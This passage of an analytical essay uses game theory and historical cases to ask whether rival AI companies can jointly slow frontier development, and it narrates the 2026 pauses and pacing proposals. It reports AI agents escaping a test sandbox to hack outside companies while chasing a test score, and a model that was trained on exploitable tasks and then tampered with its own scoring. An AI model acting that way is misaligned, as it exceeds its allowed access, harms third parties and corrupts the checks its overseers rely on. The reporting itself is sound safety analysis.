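For most AI scientists, the ability to stop depends more on who controls the research than on how much money is at stake. David Baltimore could set aside his poliovirus studies in 1974 because he ran his laboratory. A researcher at Google DeepMind or OpenAI who wanted to stop their work would have to persuade an executive or resign, even if the company had very little money.

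Pressure from outside owners cannot explain why AI executives do not stop. Dario Amodei started his career as a biologist, and he and Anthropic's other founders, several of them researchers, are better protected from shareholders than almost any other executives. If outside owners were the main obstacle, Anthropic should be among the companies most willing to pause alone. Instead it withdrew its promise to do so, citing its competitors.

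Money matters mainly because it gives staff and investors a reason to resist a decision to stop, and a modest amount can be enough. When OpenAI's employees reversed the board's decision to remove Sam Altman in 2023, the company was worth about a fourteenth of the valuation it was seeking three years later. They succeeded because they owned part of the company's value and could take their skills to Microsoft. The biologists who agreed to defer experiments in 1974 could also have moved to other laboratories, but nobody was offering to pay them more to do those experiments.

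## When a few rival firms can hold back together

When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause alone, it still committed to following the stricter safety measures if its rivals did the same. Whether several companies could keep such an agreement depends largely on what each would gain by breaking it and how soon the others would find out. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to separate these questions from how much money is at stake.

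### Four payoffs

Suppose two AI companies decide every three months whether to race or to pause. If one races while the other pauses, the one that races earns $5 billion and the other earns nothing. If both pause, each earns $3 billion. If both race, each earns $1 billion because they spend heavily to win each other's customers.

When its rival pauses, a company earns 5 by racing and 3 by pausing. When its rival races, it earns 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is the better choice either way, so in this prisoner's dilemma both companies race and earn 1, although each could have earned 3 if both had paused.

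The companies have a way out if they meet again and again, because each can punish the other later. Suppose each pauses for as long as the other has always paused, and races for good after the first breach. Economists call this a grim trigger. Let δ be the value today of a dollar that arrives next round, so that a patient company has a δ close to 1. A company that keeps to the bargain earns 3 every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A company that breaks it earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the bargain is at least as good if

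3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The top of the fraction is the one-off gain from cheating, and the bottom is the drop in income when the rival retaliates. A company that discounts the future by 10 per cent a year has a δ of about 0.98 for a three-month round, so it would easily be patient enough to keep holding back.

If every payoff is 100 times larger, the condition becomes (500 − 300)/(500 − 100), which is still 0.5. Large sums alone do not make joint restraint harder. Money matters only if it changes the four payoffs relative to each other, or relative to something that does not grow with them.

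### Adding a shared danger

The danger of AI might not grow with the money at stake. Suppose that whenever any company races, every company expects to lose 3 from accidents or a government crackdown, no matter which one caused the trouble. The table shows what one company earns in a round from money alone, then with this hazard included, and then with the same hazard and twice the money.

| Outcome for the company | Money only | Hazard of 3 | Hazard of 3, money doubled |
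|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Both pause | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Both race | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| It pauses alone | 0 | −3 | −3 |

With the hazard, racing alone earns 2 and joint restraint earns 3, so a company does best to pause if its rival pauses. If its rival races, it still does best to race, because racing earns −2 and pausing earns −3. This is a stag hunt, named after the story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts. No punishment is necessary, but each company needs some confidence that the other will pause. If a company thinks its rival will pause with probability p, pausing earns 3p − 3(1 − p) on average and racing earns 2p − 2(1 − p), so it should pause if p is above one half.

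Doubling the money brings back the prisoner's dilemma, because racing alone now earns 7 and joint restraint earns 6. So the amount of money matters, relative to the hazard the companies believe they share. If the money grows by a factor m and the hazard is h, racing alone beats joint restraint whenever 2m is greater than h.

Even then, the shared danger helps the companies hold back. The patience they need is 0.5 − h/4m, which is only 0.125 in the last column. As the money grows, this figure rises towards 0.5 but never passes it, so in this example more money can at most cancel the help from the danger.

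People who disagree about whether AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma therefore often disagree about how great the danger is. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond wrote in the summer of 2026 that the companies feel locked into one. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, denied that they were in one. He argued that the situation was so dangerous that each company had reason to stop, and that if one stopped, it would be easier for the others to stop. He added that this was not obvious and depended on how dangerous the situation was. Mowshowitz did not yet agree with him, but was much less sure than two weeks earlier.

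Two chief executives have described preferences that fit a stag hunt. When asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange as a sign that each company would slow down if its rivals did. The exchange is weak evidence, because an executive who expects no agreement risks little by saying he would welcome one.

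### When a disaster would end the profits

A fixed hazard is a suitable assumption for some dangers, such as a fine, but a catastrophe that destroyed the companies would cost them more the more they were worth. If both the money and the hazard double, racing alone earns 10 − 6 = 4 and joint restraint earns 6, so the game is still a stag hunt. The hazard includes only what a company expects to lose itself, which may be small compared with the harm to everyone else. But because a company cannot lose more than it has, growing richer at least raises the most it can lose.

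*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this case with two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

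In one illustration, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If the disaster risk is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown. Between 0.5 and 1, they may settle into racing or into keeping pace with safety, and both would be better off keeping pace. Above 1, mutual racing is no longer stable, because the leader gains by slowing down even if its rival doesn't.

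In the middle range, a small loss from slowing down alone can keep both firms racing. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader that slows down while its rival races on gets a payoff of 0.3396, against 0.3448 from racing at once. The difference is 1.5 per cent, but the leader races because it cannot count on its rival to slow down in response.

Multiplying all profits by 100 would not change these thresholds, because they depend on how fast profits grow with capability, not on how large they are. *Racing to Ruin* gives an example in which a bigger market makes restraint easier. Two firms sell the same product and use better technology to cut their costs. If the most that any buyer would pay is 5, they keep developing until time 0.59 and then stop. If it is 9, they stop at once. In the bigger market each firm already earns more, so a further cost saving adds proportionally less to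 the profit that a disaster would take away.

This suggests that racing appeals most to a company whose next model would multiply its profits, which is how OpenAI and Anthropic saw their prospects in 2026. A company with large but steady profits has less to gain from speed and as much to lose from a disaster. The conclusion depends on companies believing that a disaster could happen and counting it as their own loss. If a board thinks the risk is negligible, the first column of the table applies.

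### How much the winner takes

Money can also encourage companies to race if most of it goes to whoever finishes first. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), each company owns a stake that it keeps wherever it finishes, and the companies also compete for a prize that they are more likely to win by finishing early. A catastrophe would destroy the prize and every stake. The results depend heavily on the prize's share of the total, but they stay the same if the prize and the stakes all become 100 times larger.

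In the model, with three companies and a prize worth half the total, each company uses 50 per cent of its computing capacity to make its AI systems more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If the prize is a quarter of the total, each uses about 8 per cent and the chance falls to 49 per cent. If it is three quarters, each uses as much as the model permits and the chance rises to 81 per cent.

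These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 75 per cent from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development, and tuned the contest so that three companies would choose to spend 50 per cent. When he started from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the contest for the prize explained less of the difference between racing and joint restraint, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

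The winner's share in the real industry is hard to estimate. Two companies were each taking in $10 billion or more a quarter in late 2026, and customers did not desert Anthropic as soon as OpenAI had a better model. This suggests that the prize for being first is modest. But if one company soon gains a permanent lead by using AI systems to improve their successors, it could take nearly all of the money, and past sales would be a poor guide.

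Some companies may also have less to gain from coming first than they think. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, pointed out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that later entrants can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes, and that some studies find these advantages often outweigh those of being first.

### The number of rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model of an AI race among n teams. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is c − s, so more safety slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's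 success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between them. A team does not mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose n teams are competing, and none knows its own capability or its rivals'. Each chooses a safety level s, which is the chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, where μ measures how much capability matters relative to risk-taking. Each extra win is worth se more to the team than a rival's win, where e is the enmity between teams. The cut also adds a risk of ε to the races the team would have won anyway, which are one in n. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so every team chooses s = μ/(en), or full safety if that exceeds 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. It rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them, and falls as capability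 matters more relative to risk-taking.

The table shows the chance of disaster when μ = 2 and e = 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Halving the enmity between five teams that know nothing about any team's capability, including their own, cuts the chance of disaster from 60 per cent to 20 per cent. Adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that did not need to take risks.

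Gan reaches a similar conclusion about the number of companies. The table gives his results when companies choose their own pace and when a single rule sets the same pace for all of them.

| Who sets the pace | Computing capacity spent on capability | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two companies | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
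| Three companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The rule that suits the companies best as a group is nearly a complete halt. If the rule could delay them by at most twelve months, the chance of catastrophe would be 47 per cent.

In Gan's model, if one of the three companies adopts the slow pace alone, the others cut their spending on capability from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction is 27 per cent of what the common rule achieves, and rather more than Anthropic expected of a lone pause. But the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize, and with a smaller prize they might speed up.

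A larger group is also harder to trust. Suppose each rival will keep a bargain with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and a single breach ruins it. The chance that all rivals comply is 0.73 if a company has three of them and 0.48 if it has seven, which is too low to justify restraint in the stag hunt above. The companies at the frontier in 2026 are few enough that a bargain is conceivable.

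### A single seller in 1925

Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge. If all of them merged, only one team would remain, and one industrial halt shows how a company in that position might behave.

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that tetraethyl lead stopped petrol engines from knocking. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation in 1924 to sell it, and their control of the patents made Ethyl the only seller. That October five workers died of lead poisoning at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey, and dozens more fell ill. Workers had also died at General Motors and DuPont plants. New York City and several other places banned the fuel.

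In May 1925 Ethyl stopped sales across the United States, and the Surgeon General, the government's chief public health official, appointed a committee of experts. They examined 252 people in Ohio, most of them drivers and garage workers, and compared those exposed to leaded petrol with those who were not. In January 1926 the committee reported that it saw no good grounds for prohibiting the fuel, provided its handling was regulated. Ethyl resumed sales later that year.

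Ethyl gave up about a year's income from a product already on the market, which is more than the biologists of 1974 gave up, and its rich owners expected a great deal from the product. So large commercial stakes do not always prevent a halt. But nobody else could sell leaded petrol while Ethyl waited, so it never risked earning 0 while a rival earned 5, as in the payoff example. Its customers were still there when it came back. Ethyl also faced bans and bad publicity, and it could expect the wait to end when the committee reported.

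The Ethyl case is a guide to what several AI companies could bear if they acted together, but not to the harder problem of whether they would trust each other enough to do so. A competitor in 1925 would have had a strong incentive to keep supplying the petrol stations that Ethyl had left.

Ethyl's halt also shows that a company can stop and still learn too little. The committee had about seven months. It warned that longer exposure might still prove harmful and said studies should continue. The industry paid for most of the research in the following decades, and leaded petrol stayed on American roads until the 1990s, long after scientists had linked low levels of lead to damage in children.

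### Conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues were interested in something less drastic than a pause. They count companies as cooperating if all of them keep investing an acceptable amount in safety, even while they compete in everything else. They list five conditions that make this cooperation more likely, each corresponding to a number in the payoff example.

| Condition | In the payoff example | What might strengthen it |
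|---|---|---|
| High trust | A higher probability that the rival pauses | Openness about plans and conduct |
| Shared upside | More than 3 when both pause | Customers who pay more for safe systems |
| Low exposure | More than 0 for pausing alone | Customers who stay with a cautious company |
| Low advantage | Less than 5 for racing alone | Fines and liability for harm |
| Shared downside | Less than 1 when both race | Customers who pay less for unsafe systems |

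Trust and payoffs affect each other. A company will trust its rival more if it sees that the rival has little to gain by cheating, while a small breach can make each increasingly suspicious of the other. Askell and colleagues expected cooperation to be hardest when the leading companies are close together, because a little extra speed can then change who leads.

The payoff of 0 for pausing alone is the easiest of the five to change without any agreement. A company with long contracts, cash reserves and income from other businesses loses less by pausing while its rivals continue, so it is better able to pause first.

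Askell and colleagues also compared two American self-regulation schemes. The nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects power stations, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. They thought this might be because the nuclear institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose penalties. Similarly, the NIH's control over grants backed the biologists' later guidelines.

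A company's position in the race also seems to matter. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a race in which an unsafe option let them move faster. Players responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. They were not making decisions for real companies, but the result suggests that companies in third or fourth place would be the first to break an agreement to hold back.

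### Detecting a breach

In the payoff example, the other company notices a breach by the next round. If detection takes longer, the cheat earns 5 until its rival finds out and 1 afterwards. A company that discounts future payoffs by 10 per cent a year gains from cheating only if the breach goes undetected for more than seven years, so ordinary commercial impatience is not much of an obstacle to restraint.

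The calculation assumes that a firm that cheats loses its advantage once its rival responds. If a secret lead instead has an even chance of becoming permanent, the firm will earn either 5 or 1 in each later round, an average of 3, which is the same as it would earn through restraint. It also keeps the extra income from the first round, so it should cheat however patient it is. Askell and colleagues made a similar point in 2019, noting that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game that the companies play only once.

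In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's new capability stays hidden until it releases a product, and a firm that cheats keeps the lead it built in the meantime. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms cannot sustain joint restraint no matter how quickly they detect cheating. When the risk is high, they can sustain it no matter how long detection takes, and at intermediate risk they can do so only if the delay is short enough. With the growth rates used above and a constant risk whenever the firms are ahead of safety, raising that risk from 0.7 to 0.9 roughly triples the longest detection delay at which they can sustain restraint.

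The authors conclude that companies could benefit from revealing their internal progress, for instance by letting outside evaluators work inside them. Amodei (2026) made such evaluators the first step of the plan he proposed in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and he calls them the key to checking any commitment to slow down.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, which seems to contradict this. But a team in their model chooses its level of safety once, so news that a rival is close behind only gives it a reason to take more risks. A firm in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can respond to what its rival does, so it can retaliate when it learns of a breach, and the prospect of retaliation discourages breaches. Evaluators who reported only whether a company was keeping its word would provide the useful information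 without revealing how capable the company's models were.

Faster detection can still backfire. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that cannot restart once they have stopped, each suspecting that the other may be a type that never stops. The firms race until disaster strikes if they trust each other very little, and almost certainly do not race for ever if they trust each other a great deal. At intermediate levels of trust, either outcome is possible. Faster detection can then make things worse at first, because each firm is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop, but once detection is fast enough, stopping becomes the better choice again. The biologists of 1974 avoided this problem by announcing in one letter that they would all stop together.

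High stakes may make verification easier to afford. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that can agree to pause but may secretly carry on. Each country will pay for verification only up to what it gains from the agreement. In the first version of the payoff example, that gain is 3 − 1 = 2 a round. If all the payoffs become 100 times larger, the gain rises to 200 a round, but inspectors don't cost 100 times as much.

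### Companies that stay outside

A bargain among the leading American companies would leave others free to race. In the stag hunt above, suppose an outsider will race whatever the two companies do, and creates the same hazard of 3. Joint restraint then earns them 3 − 3 = 0, while racing alone still earns 2, so they are back in a prisoner's dilemma. If the outsider creates a hazard of less than 1, joint restraint earns more than 2 and the game is still a stag hunt. The agreement can therefore hold despite outsiders whose work is much less dangerous than its members' work.

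The number of rival firms alone is little guide to whether they can hold back together. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a 2020 survey found 72 projects in 37 countries that aimed at artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks, and several of the people behind them dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could afford to train a frontier model. But if everyone else slowed down, those who care least about safety might get there first.

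Chinese companies are the outsiders that American executives mention most. In September, as Berkowitz reported, Amodei argued that American companies can slow down only as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, allows. If they slowed down any more, he wrote, Chinese projects would overtake them and create a serious risk to national security.

If the claim is right, the size of the lead limits how much the leading companies can slow down. Suppose the American companies are six months ahead and the Chinese companies keep moving at the Americans' normal speed. The Americans could stop completely for six months, or go at half speed for twelve, before the lead disappeared. Either way, they would gain six extra months for safety research.

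Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. If the American lead over China is only some months, American companies could not gain that much time without China's agreement, the third step of his plan. Anthropic has said democracies have a substantial lead in compute, which it calls the most important ingredient of frontier models. That compute lead would give American companies more time to hold back if it slowed Chinese progress as well as delaying it.

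Amodei's limit is stricter than some of the race models imply. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader can pause while its rival catches up, and both then keep pace with safety because each expects the other to stop racing once they are level. Amodei does not expect this of China, so he would not let it draw level. His argument would be weaker if he thought China's leaders feared a disaster as much as he does, but Berkowitz saw no sign in September that anyone in China was having a similar change of heart.

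The budget also assumes that the followers' speed does not depend on the leaders'. Companies that learn from the leaders' products would slow down somewhat if those products stopped improving, so the lead would last longer than the calculation suggests. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could shorten it. Axios reported in the summer of 2026 that Chinese open-weight models were closing the gap. A company cannot recall models that people have already downloaded, so other developers could keep improving them during a pause even if the company released no new ones.

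Open publication could also help rivals hold back. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model the companies would then slow to the pace that suits them as a group. He notes that foreign rivals, which his model does not include, could also read the publications. American companies that restrained each other this way would be giving up the lead that Amodei wants to keep.

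According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a company racing to stay ahead of outsiders also has less time to study its models at each level of capability, and competition draws people and computing capacity away from safety research. Companies that keep their lead by racing therefore gain little of the time that Amodei wants the lead to give them. The lead helps only if they use it to slow down, and to do that together they would need an agreement that American antitrust law might not allow.

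## What AI companies did after calling for a slowdown in 2026

AI companies had no joint agreement to hold back in the summer of 2026, but two of them stopped part of their work. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The agents were trying to raise their score on a test of hacking skill. Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, Axios reported.

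The biologists in 1974 acted on a danger that nobody had demonstrated, whereas OpenAI stopped after an accident. Over the next four months, the leading companies announced many more measures. Some committed them to very little, so it helps to know what the company gave up under each measure, when the measure would end, whether outsiders could check it, and whether the company kept to it when a rival moved ahead.

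### The employees' letter

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which soon had 1,224 signers. They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing the whole field, because each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

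The open letter from frontier lab employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz stressed this in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* and thought it explained why so many senior people could sign. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. By the evening of 28 July, the signers included 546 people at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google, or about 10, 3 and 2 per cent of each company's workforce, based on LinkedIn staff numbers. SpaceXAI was notably absent.

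Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter within hours. Endorsing it required no sacrifice, and OpenAI said a slower pace would be needed "at some point in the future". *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry later credited the letter with the training pauses that followed. That explanation does not fit OpenAI well, because Altman was already talking about its halt when the letter came out. The letter may have made it easier for both companies to admit their pauses publicly.

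### The summer pauses

Companies first pretrain a model on an enormous body of text and other data. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards success. The model can learn to cheat here if cheating earns the reward.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, details the company's halt. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed on 31 August. Anthropic's models had also got into real computer systems during hacking tests, in three cases because an outside tester had mistakenly left an internet connection open.

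| Company | What it stopped | For how long | Position when it reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Running frontier models on research computers where they could execute code or reach the internet | Until each task met new controls | Some tasks running again |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Over |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | No date given | Still on hold |
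| Anthropic | Hacking tests of unreleased models by outside testers | No length given | Running again |
| Anthropic | Its own hacking tests of those models | "Briefly" | Running again |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks | Most running again |

The pauses were narrower than the headlines suggested. During its pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on its products, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). This was still the first time the company had paused any development for safety.

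OpenAI said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Forlini that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even $15 million is only a few hours of OpenAI's revenue. The delay to its research probably cost much more.

The new monitoring may become the largest burden, because it has no end date. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. If they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they have to pause the run. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the work it covers.

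OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on dangerous capabilities, already committed the company to pausing development if a model became a "critical" cybersecurity risk. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached that level. It stopped the Astra work that did not meet its strictest security standard, let the rest continue, and slowed the release. The company was also rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The delay was short, and customers were using Astra by the autumn.

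Anthropic and OpenAI each held back without any assurance that the other would. On 14 August Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, said publicly that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its new report. OpenAI announced its own pause four days later. On 31 August Anthropic revealed that it had also paused some training. That pause had probably begun before it published the August report. Each company had a reason to stop whatever the other did, because the work it stopped was the most likely to cause another break-in, for which it would have been blamed.

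Staff may also have had some influence. Several senior safety researchers had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more would have left without a pause. In 2023 OpenAI's employees reversed a board decision by threatening to leave, and in 2026 a similar threat seems to have worked in favour of caution.

Anthropic's most expensive measures came before the July incidents. Starting in April, it moved about 150 product engineers, nearly 3 per cent of its staff by LinkedIn's count, to security and related work. It took some researchers off pretraining and reinforcement learning, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams returned to their old work by early summer. Anthropic also froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks.

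Anthropic gave evidence that repairing training tasks was useful. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. If this is right, a pause to repair the tasks addresses one cause of the summer's break-ins, and a company that waited and then resumed training on the same tasks would gain little.

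METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed OpenAI's break-in and was due to review Anthropic's incidents, but everything known about how long the pauses lasted comes from the companies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued instead that companies should give themselves enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard rather than aim for a fixed delay. The trouble with her approach is that the company decides when it has met the standard.

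### Nine hours in September

On 12 September the leaders of four rival companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, quoted the essay and wrote, "Dario is right." At 12.30 p.m. Altman agreed that the companies needed to pace the frontier. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

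Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The Hugging Face break-in had also persuaded him that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He worried that such a group might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

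He also said he had not supported the pause proposed in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 models could deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers could use the extra time.

Amodei wanted companies to take long enough to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He said explicitly that he was not calling for a halt to training or technical progress. His plan had three steps: evaluators working inside every frontier company, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators.

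He set out a range of possible agreements with countries such as China. According to Huamani and Chan, he thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest to reach. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. He thought slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage.

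Nobody specified how much AI development should slow. Berkowitz wondered whether the companies agreed on what slowing down meant, or on what evaluators would do. Neither Musk's post nor Hassabis's committed his company to anything. Altman had gone a little further by postponing OpenAI's share offering, partly for safety reasons. That night David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

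Altman partly took up the challenge, but he did not promise to train more slowly. Within four days he called Amodei's evaluators a "great idea", promised that OpenAI would have them too, and said that his company did not need a new law or an antitrust exemption before it dealt with safety.

### The White House accord and the evaluators

On 29 September the White House announced a voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Amodei, it recommended steps similar to Anthropic's evaluators for the whole industry. Because the accord is voluntary, it cannot stop a company from training as fast as it likes, and two months later Amodei was asking for a legal speed limit. In September the White House had also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which might help both countries respond to an accident but would not slow AI development.

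Bringing in independent evaluators was a more definite change. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each group works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

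OpenAI matched this unilateral step within about two months. Amodei has long argued that this can happen and calls it a "race to the top". In his second essay he described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Once a few had done so, he wrote, the other companies became much more interested in those practices. But accepting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than a delay and does not make a company fall behind, so OpenAI's agreement is weak evidence that rivals would match a delay that set them back.

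Evaluators with this kind of access could confirm that a company had not started a training run, but they could not tell whether the company was "pacing" until it stated its intended pace.

### Signs of acceleration

By November there was no public evidence of a slowdown. On the 5th the Associated Press reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as a year earlier (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, ABC News, 2026). The finding is awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower progress eight weeks before, but much of the acceleration came before his call. Amodei had written in September that progress had sped up sharply since the summer. The finding shows that Anthropic had not returned to its earlier speed, but it doesn't show whether the company was moving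 more slowly than it might have without the call.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (20 November 2026) measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours, and METR estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase per year.

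These figures are also a poor test of the September promises, because companies had begun training most of the models before then. A slowdown that started in September would show up in public models only some months later. The figures do show how small the summer pauses were beside the general trend, since two weeks is about an eighth of the doubling time.

Companies also kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model for everyday tasks, in the same month as Amodei's first essay. By November the testing firm Artificial Analysis was scoring Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. None of this broke a promise, because Amodei had said that progress would still seem fast.

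### What Anthropic stopped in November

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Most of it proposes a law that would require companies to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to submit to testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders. They would also have to admit evaluators and wait before using a much stronger model to improve future ones. The government could block training or release if the danger to the public was unacceptable.

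Amodei then said that Anthropic, without a law requiring it, had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied by January (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026).

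This delay went further than the summer pauses because it was not a reaction to an accident and it affected the company's most important project. Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause alone in February, yet nine months later it chose to pause alone on a small scale. A company in a strict prisoner's dilemma would not do this unless the delay brought other benefits, such as the recruits and goodwill that Amodei hopes for.

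Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The method used earlier for a three-month pause gives a rough idea of what that might cost. If Anthropic's quarterly revenue of $17 billion would otherwise double in a year, a six-week standstill in its growth would cost $7 billion to $8 billion over that year. The real figure is probably much smaller, because the company did not stand still.

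Anthropic's shares had dipped below their offer price the week before, but they rose about 8 per cent to $98.85 on the morning of the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. One morning's trading is thin evidence, and other news may have moved the price, but the rise is some evidence against the idea that a listed company cannot mention a delay without frightening its shareholders.

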